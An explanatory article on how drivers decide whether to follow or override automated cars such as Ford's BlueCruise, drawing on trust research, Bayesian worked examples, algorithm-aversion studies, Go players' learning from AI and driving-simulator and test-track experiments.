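# Following or Overriding Automated Cars: Whether Drivers Learn from Machine Decisions or Resist Them

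## The driver's choice to follow or override an automated car

Many cars now on sale can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on some roads while the driver supervises. When such a car does something unexpected, the driver can let it continue, assuming its sensors have detected something a person missed, or override it by braking, steering, accelerating or switching the system off. People who drive themselves in the same traffic also choose whether to copy what the automated cars do.

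A driver is in the middle lane of a motorway in a Ford F-150 pickup, hands in their lap while the BlueCruise system steers. The pickup begins to slide left within its lane, though the road is straight and nothing in view explains the movement. The movement may be deliberate. According to Ford's software update notice, *2022-2023 MY F-150 Image Processing Module A*, BlueCruise 1.4 shifts the vehicle slightly away from large vehicles in adjacent lanes, and a heavy truck may be in the blind spot on the right. It may also be a fault. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) note in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* that a car can drift when its software fails to detect one edge of the lane and follows some other marking on the road. At first the two movements can look the same from the driver's seat.

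The driver has little time to override a car that is drifting out of its lane. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a pickup 2 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so at a sideways speed of 0.4 metres per second it reaches the line in two seconds. In the earlier laboratory studies that Mole and colleagues cite, drivers needed roughly one to two seconds to react to an unannounced steering failure, even when the need to steer was obvious. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study with 32 drivers, reports steering reactions of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, including the time taken to return the hands to the wheel. A driver who first checks the mirror for a truck may not have time to steer before the pickup reaches the line.

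In the forum thread *Does your BlueCruise hug the right lane?*, one owner asks whether the car really moves over for a big truck, "or am I crazy?", and is told that it does. In *BlueCruise quirks*, Sinclair63 complains that the car slides left even though there is occasionally another large truck in the fast lane, so he has to steer back to the middle. Two forum posts don't show how often this happens, but they illustrate how a slide that helps with one truck alongside can do harm if there is a second on the other side.

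### Who must watch and who may intervene

Whether a person in the car can choose to follow or override the automation depends on its level. SAE International, an engineers' association, and the standards body ISO define the usual scale in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). It runs from Level 0 to Level 5, of which Levels 2 to 4 matter for supervision.

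At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to step in at any time. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes this in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor." Ford classes BlueCruise as Level 2 even though it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Under the standard, someone who stops watching the road while a driver-support feature is running is negligent but is still the driver.

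At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver no longer has to keep watch. The car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver must resume control when it issues a takeover request. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, states the rule as "When the feature requests, you must drive." Under the standard, a Level 3 system is expected to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, and the driver is expected to respond to a failure that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre. The driver is not expected to notice a puzzling drift, but one who happens to look up and see it may still want to act.

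At Level 4 the system needs no human driver within its operating limits, and the standard allows manufacturers to block a takeover if that lowers the risk of a crash. Driverless taxis work this way. Waymo bars riders from the driver's seat and tells them not to touch the steering wheel, accelerator or brake. A rider who dislikes the ride can tap "Pull over", and the car then finds a safe spot to stop, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. This ends the trip but gives the rider no say over the manoeuvre that alarmed them, so a passenger who distrusts the car still cannot override its driving decisions.

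Human drivers in other vehicles are in a different position again. They cannot override the automated car, receive no signals from it and may not know that it is automated. But they can decide how to drive their own cars, including whether to leave the same gap it leaves or slow down where it slows down. Researchers can therefore infer little about these drivers from studies of supervising drivers, or vice versa.

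### Four outcomes

How a supervising driver's choice turns out depends only on whether the car's action was right and whether the driver let it stand. The action is right if it is at least as good as what the driver would have done instead.

| | Driver follows | Driver overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Car right** | Correct follow: the pickup moves away from a truck and the driver lets it | Unneeded override: the driver steers back towards the truck |
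| **Car wrong** | Missed override: the pickup follows a false lane marking and the driver lets it | Correct override: the driver steers back before the pickup crosses the line |

The table puts ties in the top row, which is a little harsh on drivers who step in when either action would have been fine. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), a paper about AI advice in general, uses a separate row for cases where the machine and the person do about equally well, and allows for outcomes that are merely benign. The table here also classifies decisions by their results, not by whether they were reasonable. A driver who steers back from an unexplained drift may have acted reasonably on what they could see, even if a truck was there. How much a surprising move should count as evidence in the car's favour depends on how the car's record compares with the driver's.

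Once a driver overrides the car, nobody can observe what it would have done next. Judging whether a real override was needed therefore requires a reconstruction or a simulation, and the result is only as reliable as its assumptions.

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it does not show whether drivers judged well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the arithmetic for an AI adviser that is right 66.7% of the time and whose advice people follow 66.7% of the time. The equivalent in a car would be 30 surprising manoeuvres, 20 right and 10 wrong, of which the driver overrides 10. If the driver overrides the 10 wrong ones, all 30 end well. If the driver instead overrides 10 of the right ones, only 10 end well, even though the override rate is the same.

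If the car is right in a share *p* of manoeuvres and the driver follows in a share *r*, the share of good outcomes can lie anywhere between |*p* + *r* − 1| and 1 − |*p* − *r*|. If both are 99%, the range is 98% to 100%. At 98%, the driver has missed every one of the car's errors and overridden an equal number of sound manoeuvres. With a reliable car, the overall score can therefore be high even when the driver's supervision contributes nothing. The share of wrong manoeuvres that the driver stops and the share of right ones that the driver leaves alone are more informative when measured separately.

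An unneeded override is often a small tug at the wheel that nobody remembers, while failing to override when necessary can end in a collision. But an unneeded override can be the more dangerous mistake if the driver steers back towards a truck or brakes hard in front of a vehicle following closely, so taking over whenever in doubt also carries risk.

### Letting the car continue, agreeing, copying and learning

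A driver who does nothing while the pickup moves left may have seen the truck and thought the move sensible, seen nothing and assumed there was a reason for the move, or been looking at their phone. All three drivers let the pickup continue, but only the first agreed with the move.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and found the same confusion in the measurements. Some of the experiments count how often people agree with the advice or switch to it, but neither count shows whether relying on it was appropriate. The usual remedy, used in 20 of the 22 experiments, is to have people give their own answer before they see the AI's. Cases where the two answers already match are left out of the scoring because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, one cannot tell whether the person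 relied on the AI or just reached the same view.

An automated car acts first, and the driver forms a judgement, if at all, while the car is already moving. Drivers who don't intervene may therefore agree with the car, defer to it, not be paying attention or, sometimes, be unable to override it. In the simulator study with 32 drivers, 25 could not override false emergency braking by pressing the accelerator. A log that counted only completed overrides would record all 25 as having followed the car.

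Drivers copy automated cars when they adopt behaviour they have seen in those cars nearby while driving manually themselves, such as keeping a longer time headway (the time in seconds between one vehicle passing a point and the next vehicle passing it). Carry-over is a closely related effect in which a person's manual driving changes after their own car's automation has driven them for a while. Both can happen without the person agreeing with the behaviour or understanding it, and people can pick up bad habits as easily as good ones.

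Learning is a lasting change of judgement that improves decisions. The owner of the pickup has learned something if, months later, they respond to a slide to the left by glancing right, then let the slide continue if a truck is there but steer back if there is none, or if there is a second truck on the left. An owner who simply stops reacting to slides may also have changed permanently, but their missed overrides will rise along with their correct follows. To show learning, a study has to follow the same people over time and count both missed and unnecessary overrides, preferably in situations they have not met before. Such studies are rare even in research on AI advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that most experiments there score each interaction separately and few trace how reliance develops.

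### Trust and its calibration

Trust often determines whether a driver with two seconds to decide follows or overrides the car. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the standard definition. Applied to driving, trust is the attitude that the car will serve the driver's goals in a situation that is uncertain and exposes the driver to harm. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when it is too complex, or events too unforeseen, for them to understand it fully. Few owners could explain how their car finds the edge of a lane, so they rely on trust.

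Trust calibration is how closely a driver's trust matches what the car can do in the situation at hand. The situation matters because a car that holds its lane well on a dry motorway may fail to do so in roadworks, and one general level of trust cannot fit both. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the car's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

People can come to overtrust a machine even when their experience of it is accurate. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Each day they could enjoy an outing or make a dull trip to check on the cat. The robot worked almost without fault until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. By then, participants' trust had risen and they were checking less often. Imagining a cat left with a robot is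 very different from driving, but a driver supervising an automated car has a similar experience of many days without a problem.

The term "disuse", which describes behaviour rather than feelings, comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 sorted the ways people handle automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Lee and See define disuse as rejecting what the automation can do, and misuse as relying on it where its assumptions do not hold. Never switching on BlueCruise is disuse, and so, on a small scale, is cancelling every lane shift. Lee and See also point out that reliance comes in degrees. For example, a driver can leave the system on with both hands hovering near the wheel, or nudge the car back towards the centre of the lane without switching anything off. Such a nudge is an override but not a disengagement, which is any switch from automated to manual control, whether the driver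 or the system starts it.

Inferring drivers' trust directly from their behaviour is often a mistake. Ullrich and colleagues treat continued use as a measure of trust but warn that it may only be habit. Early takeovers are equally ambiguous. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites interviews with 26 safety drivers, who supervise automated cars during testing. These drivers took over early because they had to cope with defective software. If the software is that bad, early takeovers may show that drivers' trust matches the car's reliability.

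### What makes a scenario complex

The drifting pickup is a fairly simple case, with one movement and two likely explanations. A driver has more to check when there are more road users nearby. In the simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a Level 2 car met two motorcycles and, without warning, steered onto a path that would hit one of them from the side. The other was in no danger, and the researchers varied where the threatened one rode. To prevent a collision, drivers had to keep track of both motorcycles, work out which one the car had failed to detect, and override the car. The researchers had told them that the system might detect objects falsely, so they at least knew to expect errors.

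When hazards are hidden, the car and the driver each have only part of the information. The car's radar may detect a vehicle that the driver cannot see, and a driver who sees a ball roll into the road may guess that a child will follow. So when a driver sees no reason for the car's decision, that is weaker evidence against the decision than it feels.

Unclear rules make it harder to judge whether a driver was right to follow or override the car. If a parked van blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid line, competent drivers will disagree about whether to wait or go, and there may be no fact about whether the car was right. People may also rely on the machine most when they are least able to check it. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise in a task rely too heavily on AI advice, and more so as the task gets harder, although most of that evidence comes from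 lay volunteers working on low-stakes tasks.

Extra time to take over helps drivers less than one might expect. Mole and colleagues had people supervise a simulated car on a bend and introduced steering errors of varying severity. For every additional second before the car would have left the lane, drivers reacted about 0.64 seconds later, so the time remaining when they took over grew by only 0.36 seconds. They only had to keep the car between the edges of the road and did not have to judge whether there was a good reason for it to drift.

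## Theory: when a surprising manoeuvre is a reason to trust the car

The case for letting a puzzling manoeuvre continue runs as follows.

1. The car has sensors that the driver lacks, so it can detect hazards that the driver cannot see.
2. Engineers designed and tested the car, so it seldom makes a large movement for no reason.
3. When it does something odd, it is therefore probably responding to a hazard the driver has missed.
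4. The driver should therefore let it continue.

The claim about sensors is truer of some cars than others. Radar at the rear corners can track a truck in the blind spot while the driver looks ahead. Tesla, however, dropped radar in favour of cameras alone. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) links this change to phantom braking, which is sudden braking for no visible reason. Cameras can cover every direction at once, which a person cannot do, but fog and glare impair them as they impair human eyesight.

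Testing can show that a car rarely swerves without cause on the roads where its engineers tried it. It is weaker evidence of how the car will behave at an unusual junction or after a recent software update. According to Nordhoff and De Winter, Tesla emailed drivers trying FSD Beta, its automation for city streets and highways, to warn that the system might malfunction at the worst moment.

The third step is the weakest, because faults also produce surprising manoeuvres. A driver may be unable to explain why the car moved sideways, whether it was following a false lane marking or avoiding a truck the driver hadn't noticed. Drivers are not surprised when the car brakes for a pedestrian they have seen, so the manoeuvres that surprise them are a mixture of faults and responses to things they missed. Whether a surprising manoeuvre is a reason to trust the car depends on how common each kind is.

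### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and do not describe any real car. Suppose that a hidden hazard is present in 1% of the situations a car meets, and that the car swerves for 90% of those hazards. Let *f* be the share of hazard-free situations in which it swerves anyway. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, then yields:

P(hazard, given a swerve) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × *f*)

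If *f* is 0.1%, the probability that there is a hazard when the car swerves is about 0.90. If *f* is 5%, the probability is about 0.15. In 1,000 situations, both cars would swerve for nine of the ten hazards, but the first would also swerve about once when there was no hazard, and the second about 50 times.

A driver who can't tell which swerves had a cause can still judge the car by how often it swerves. If only ten situations in a thousand contain a hidden hazard and the car swerves in nearly 60 of the thousand, most of its swerves must be unnecessary, however good its sensors are. An odd manoeuvre is therefore strong evidence of a hazard only if the car rarely makes odd manoeuvres.

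The answer also depends on what the driver can see. If a glance at the mirrors would reveal nine hazards in ten and the driver sees nothing, the probability of a hazard drops from 0.90 to about 0.48, even with the better car. But glancing takes time, and the driver in the drifting pickup case had only about two seconds.

Probability alone does not settle what to do, because the two mistakes can have different costs. If *p* is the probability of a hazard, overriding is the better choice when

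*p* × (cost of cancelling a needed swerve) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of following a groundless one).

If cancelling a needed swerve and following a groundless one are equally bad, the driver should override when *p* is below 0.5. If cancelling a needed swerve is ten times worse, the driver should override only when *p* is below 1/11, or about 0.09. If following a groundless swerve is ten times worse, because there is a truck in the lane the car is moving into, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91.

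| Groundless swerves, as a share of hazard-free situations | Probability of a hazard after a swerve | Equal costs | Cancelling a needed swerve is ten times worse | Following a groundless swerve is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | Follow | Follow | Override, narrowly |
| 5% | 0.15 | Override | Follow | Override |

A driver may therefore do best to follow a swerve by the worse car even though it is probably a mistake, and to override one by the better car even though it is probably justified. Drivers can often judge part of the danger because they can see where the car is going, even when they can't see why. The owner of the pickup may have no idea why it is moving left but can check whether the left lane is empty.

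The example assumes that the driver can override in time and that doing so puts the car back on a safe path. It also gives the driver only two choices, although a driver might slow down without changing direction. Few drivers could estimate *f* for their own car.

### What drivers may do instead

A driver with two seconds to decide does not work through Bayes' rule. Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how people choose between a machine's judgement and their own, and these make different predictions about drivers.

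In the 1990s, Lee and Moray studied operators running a simulated plant and proposed that people weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in doing the job themselves. Lee and See later included this comparison in their wider account of trust. Summarizing the rule for driving, Nordhoff and De Winter say that people tend to engage the automation when they think it is more reliable than they are, and to disengage it when they have more confidence in themselves. By this rule, experienced drivers should override more often than novices, and the same driver should override more on a familiar road than on an unfamiliar one in the rain.

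This comparison can mislead drivers even when they judge both sides correctly. Someone may be a better driver than the car overall and still be wrong to override it when a truck is in the blind spot, because skill does not help with a hazard they don't know about. The result in the worked example depends on how often this kind of manoeuvre has a hidden cause, and general confidence is a poor guide to that.

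Parasuraman and Riley's distinction between misuse and disuse describes how reliance can go wrong over time. False alarms push people towards disuse, so a driver may stop switching the system on after several episodes of phantom braking. A long run without trouble encourages misuse. The distinction is less useful for predicting how a driver will respond to a single swerve.

#### Algorithm aversion

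*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) begins with an example from driving. Someone who leaves their usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late as a result will probably dismiss the mistake. If their GPS had made the same mistake, they might be reluctant to use it again. The researchers propose that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same error.

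They tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers and predicted how real students had ranked among their classmates. One group first made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answers. Another saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students along with the right answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions for ten more students or on the model's.

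People who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even though its predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own only $1.38. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's predictions and their own had seen the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no predictions and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who saw their own errors did not lose a statistically significant amount of confidence in themselves.

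Some loss of confidence was reasonable, since the model's predictions in the first experiment missed by 23 percentiles on average, but participants were mistaken to prefer their own, which missed by 27. The gap was much wider when they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, with people making nearly twice as much error as the model. Seeing the model's results still put them off using it, though less consistently. Among participants who had seen the model make better predictions, the effect was not statistically significant in a version with 410 people (p = 0.11), but it was in a repeat with 1,036 (p = 0.002). Dietvorst and colleagues ran the repeat because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

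Pride does not fully explain the aversion, because participants also showed it when choosing between the model and a stranger's predictions. But self-confidence does seem to matter. In one experiment, some participants earned a bonus for coming within 20 percentiles of the right answer, an easier target than the others had. They were more confident in their own predictions than the others were (3.20 against 2.67) and chose the model less often, although they rated the model about the same. Lee and Moray's comparison predicts this result. However, most people who were equally confident in the model and themselves still chose their own predictions.

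If drivers behave in the same way, a single bout of phantom braking will make them override more often, including when the car is right, and they will continue to do so even if the car has a better record than they do. The parallel is loose because participants had to choose one method outright, for ten predictions in three of the experiments and for a single prediction in the other two, whereas a driver can make a small correction. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) argue that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Drivers may therefore tolerate an imperfect car for longer if they can adjust what it does without switching it off.

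A sharp loss of trust after one error can also be reasonable. Suppose a driver is 90% sure of having the better car from the worked example, which swerves without cause 0.1% of the time, rather than the worse car, which does so 5% of the time. If the car swerves on a plainly empty road, the driver should be only about 15% sure of having the better car, because the worse one is 50 times as likely to do that. But if the same swerve comes after 100 hazard-free situations without one, the driver should still be about 96% sure. Aversion is a mistake when the driver lets one vivid error outweigh a long record that they have good reason to count.

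#### Algorithm appreciation

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and could revise them after receiving advice. Participants shifted their estimates further towards the same advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people. The preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and national-security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did.

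The two findings conflict less than their names suggest, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had seen no predictions also had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70 in the first experiment). New owners might therefore trust the car at first and stop trusting it after the first fault they notice. Experienced drivers, who have more confidence in their own judgement, might trust it less from the start.

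Both lines of research concern advice that people have time to consider. A driver who is averse to relying on the car may still follow it because they react too slowly to override it.

#### Social learning

The psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory explains how people acquire behaviour by watching others. They must notice the behaviour, remember it, be able to reproduce it and have a reason to do so, such as seeing it rewarded. The theory applies mainly to people who drive themselves among automated cars. A driver who notices that automated cars leave long gaps may start to do the same if those cars seem to have a smoother journey. If other drivers keep cutting into the gaps, the theory predicts that the driver will not copy the automated cars.

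People can also fail to copy a method that is better than their own. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) cites research on chess masters as evidence that even experts stay with a familiar solution when a better one is available. Drivers of other cars, however, can watch automated cars repeatedly before deciding whether to copy them. Later experiments and traffic recordings test whether they do.

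### How Go players learned from surprising moves

The board game Go offers the most detailed record of experts learning from a machine's unexpected decisions. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game proved strong, though it first looked like a blunder. *Learning to Play* (2026) quotes the European champion Fan Hui, who recalled that many players thought the stone was in the wrong place. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), the estimated chance of a human professional playing the move was about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game, and anyone who had assumed that the program knew better would have been right. Within months, professionals were experimenting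 with similar moves.

That assumption is not always safe even in Go. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports three games that a program of strong professional standard played against two professionals. The program lost one, largely because of a weakness that had also affected early versions of KataGo, another leading program.

To measure what professionals learned from the new programs, Shin and colleagues took more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021 and used KataGo to find the move it rated best in each position. They marked down each human move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

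Novel moves, meaning the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before, improved most. Before the programs arrived, these moves were worse than other moves by about 0.61 percentage points of winning probability. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap. Players also left familiar sequences earlier than before.

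Shin and colleagues found evidence that Go players had not simply memorized the programs' moves. Play improved even among the 60% or so of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21 the sequence was new in 99% of games, so players could hardly have memorized the right reply.

Professional Go players do not seem to have learned much just from watching the machine win. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. For the first 19 months after Lee's defeat, players could study AlphaGo's moves but could not check other positions with the program, and their play barely improved. In October 2017 the open-source program Leela Zero appeared, and soon players had tools that showed how a program would answer any move and how it rated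 each player's chances. The quality of their first 50 moves then rose clearly. Professionals who could not use the programs because they were doing military service did not improve, which makes a general improvement in Go teaching a less likely explanation.

The 2020 paper concludes that people learn from a machine's reasoning rather than from its actions alone. The evidence fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because the new programs also let professionals practise as much as they liked and check their own games. Either could have helped without any insight into how a program reasons. Some of the delay may also be the time it takes to absorb a new style.

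Other studies also found that the change was greatest early in the game. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 moves and found that players' moves improved and matched a program's suggestions more closely, especially in the opening. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) reports that professionals' moves matched the machine's preferences much more often after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves.

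*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the fates of separate groups of stones depend on one another, so that a single move can affect several parts of the board. It found that professionals' games became more entangled in this way between 1980 and 2026 and moved closer to those of strong programs. But the increase began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, so AlphaGo cannot have started it. The players also took on more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs, since human error rates still rose as fights accumulated while the programs' stayed low.

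Superhuman programs may have changed professionals' choice of openings less than the quality of their play. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review, describes the programs' effect on openings as modest and short-lived when viewed across four centuries of recorded games. Professionals could still have become better at choosing among openings, and at playing the moves that follow, without permanently abandoning the old ones.

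### Why a driver cannot learn as Go players did

Professionals could spend months replaying AlphaGo's 37th move and trying alternatives before accepting or rejecting it. In the tournaments that Cerioli and colleagues studied, players often had several hours to think during a single game. A driver whose car is drifting towards the next lane has to decide whether to override it before any such study is possible.

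Go players also get much clearer feedback than drivers do. Every game has a result, and a program can estimate how each alternative move would have changed a player's chances of winning. A driver who lets the pickup slide left and comes to no harm may never discover whether there was anything to avoid, and one who steers back does not find out what would have happened otherwise. Either driver can repeat a mistake for years and take each safe journey as confirmation that the choice was right.

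In Go, moreover, both players see the whole board. A program plays better because it evaluates positions better, so a person with enough time can play out the continuation and see why a move works. A car's advantage may instead be that it has detected something the driver has not seen, such as a truck. More thought will not reveal the truck, so the driver has to look or the car has to display what it detected.

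Go players also knew that the program was better than they were. Shin and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that a machine must be superhuman before anyone can use it to grade human decisions, because a machine that only matches humans has no authority over the people it assesses. A Level 2 car requires a supervisor who can correct it, so when the car and driver disagree, the driver cannot treat the car's choice as the right answer.

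The Go results suggest that drivers might still learn from manoeuvres that recur. Professionals improved in their openings, which recur from game to game, but Shin and colleagues found no such improvement in moves 51 to 140, where positions are more complicated and less alike. A swerve on an unfamiliar road is more like those later positions. BlueCruise's shift away from large vehicles is closer to an opening, because it happens repeatedly and Ford has published the reason for it. An owner can read the explanation at home and check for a truck the next time the pickup moves over.

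## Simulator and test-track experiments: accepting or rejecting the car's decisions

An automated car that coordinates with other automated cars can drive through a busy crossing without slowing down, which looks like a mistake from the driver's seat. Andersen, Köslich and colleagues (2017), in *Do We Blindly Trust Self-Driving Cars?*, put 73 people in a simulated car that did this and told them they could take control at any point. The car was right to keep going because it had synchronized with the five cars around it, and braking halfway across would probably have been dangerous.

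The ride lasted just under two minutes. The car passed a crossing where most of the other cars had human drivers, then a pedestrian, and finally the crossing with five automated cars. The car stayed silent for 15 participants. For the other 58, a synthetic voice described what the car was doing and why, and these participants' rides differed only in how many cars the voice reported at the last crossing. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Andersen and colleagues give.

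| Voice's report at the last crossing | Participants | Braked | Noticed the false report | Noticed it and did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | – | – |
| Five cars (correct) | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| Two cars (false) | 16 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| No cars (false) | 27 | 20 | 18 | 2 |

When the car was silent, 8 of 15 participants braked, compared with 3 of 15 when it correctly reported five cars. A short, accurate report may be enough to stop people interrupting a sound manoeuvre, but the evidence from such small groups is weak. If the report made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would be about 6% by a chi-square test, the kind Andersen and colleagues used, and about 13% by Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small groups.

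Silence did not make people brake more at other points in the ride. None of the 15 people in the silent car braked at the first crossing, and 2 braked for the pedestrian. Of the 58 who heard the voice, 2 braked at the first crossing and 7 braked for the pedestrian. Andersen and colleagues point out that the car slowed well in advance at both places, so people could feel what it was doing.

When the voice reported two cars, 7 of 16 participants noticed the error, and 5 of those 7 still did nothing. One explanation was "It's a machine, it must know best." When the voice reported no cars, 20 of 27 braked, including 16 of the 18 who noticed the error. The other four who braked had not noticed it, so they may have been reacting to the sight of the traffic. Several participants who missed an error said they had stopped listening closely because the car had done so well until then.

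Andersen and colleagues treat braking as the correct response when the car reported no cars, and conclude that people trust the car even when they shouldn't. But the car drove the same way in all four groups, and only the voice was wrong. In hindsight, none of the 33 people who braked at the last crossing needed to, and the participant who said "I trust the programming more than the voice" was right. Still, given what they could know at the time, people had good reason to brake when the car reported an empty crossing with five cars in front of it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people treat a mistaken explanation than of how often they miss a dangerous manoeuvre.

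The experiment was also small, and its sample was unusual. Of the 73 participants, 64 were students, 58 were men, and 58 had programming or robotics experience. Andersen and colleagues doubt that the same people would notice an error after a long drive, and acknowledge that real danger might have changed the results.

Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire emergency with artificial smoke, and all 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half of them had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. However, they may have been trusting the researchers, since volunteers could reasonably have assumed that the researchers controlled both the smoke and the robot and would not let anyone get hurt. Similarly, in any simulator experiment, drivers who accept the car's decisions may be trusting the researchers rather than the car.

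### Drivers who saw the obstacle and did nothing

Drivers can also trust a car to act when it will not. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automation, the vehicle ahead suddenly left the lane, exposing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of the 76 drivers who had to avoid the obstacle themselves, 21 hit it while looking at it.

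In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed video of those 76 drives to find out when each driver reacted. The drives took place in a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg. Both experiments were Wizard-of-Oz studies, in which a hidden human controls a vehicle that participants believe is or may be automated. Here, a safety driver controlled the car from the back seat.

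The drivers had been well prepared. Sixteen read instructions and 60 received classroom training. The researchers told them that the car might leave some things to the driver, such as objects in the lane, and that they could steer or brake at any time. The researchers also sent reminders to drivers who looked away too long or too often.

The obstacle first came into view over a crest, about 11 seconds ahead, then disappeared behind the vehicle in front and reappeared about three seconds ahead. The car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, seven never put a hand on the wheel, ten never steered and none braked.

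Making drivers hold the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to. In the experiment that compared the two rules directly, drivers with their hands on the wheel steered no earlier than the others. Holding the wheel might matter more in a car that drifts sideways, like the pickup on the motorway, because the driver may then counter-steer by reflex, as Pipkorn and colleagues suggest. They also cite a study in which drivers coped better with a lane drift that came without warning when the car made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road.

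Trust was much more closely related to whether drivers crashed. After the drive, each driver rated how far they had trusted the automation to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 with high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in between did. The high-trust and low-trust groups first showed surprise at about the same time, a little over seven seconds before reaching the obstacle. Low-trust drivers then steered a median of 1.91 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.10 seconds for high-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, the difference is about 16 metres.

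Drivers gave their ratings after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers. Someone who has just hit an inflatable car has a motive to say they expected the automation to brake. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. Yet 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, even though the researchers had told them otherwise. How late they moved is consistent with that expectation.

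### Looking without seeing a need to act

A driver can recognize an obstacle and still believe that the car will deal with it. Pipkorn and colleagues explain this with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and reacts when a prediction fails. An obstacle looks larger as the car approaches it, and a driver in manual control takes this as a signal to brake or steer. But a driver who expects the automation to brake also expects the obstacle to keep looking larger for a while first, so nothing seems wrong for the first second or so. By the time the obstacle looks larger than the driver expected, it may be too late to steer.

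The theory is plausible, but the Gothenburg experiments did not test it directly. Pipkorn and colleagues cite in support an earlier study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. When the system failed silently and the car ahead braked, drivers using it braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who never expected their car to slow down. The theory does not explain why 25 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that those drivers were still tracking the vehicle ahead, while the ones who crashed were paying only general attention to the scene.

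*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) offers some evidence for this. The researchers examined where 54 of the drivers had looked during the half hour before the obstacle appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they paid little attention to the road ahead, responded slowly to reminders, or fixed their gaze too rigidly on the centre of the road. An algorithm that combined all three patterns very accurately identified the drivers who crashed, but Tivesten and colleagues developed it from the same set of experiments, so it would need testing on new drivers before anyone could rely on it.

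When people steer, their eyes guide their hands from moment to moment. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how this link breaks when the car steers, because where the driver looks no longer affects where the car goes. It cites an experiment on avoiding obstacles in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers but drove less steadily after taking over.

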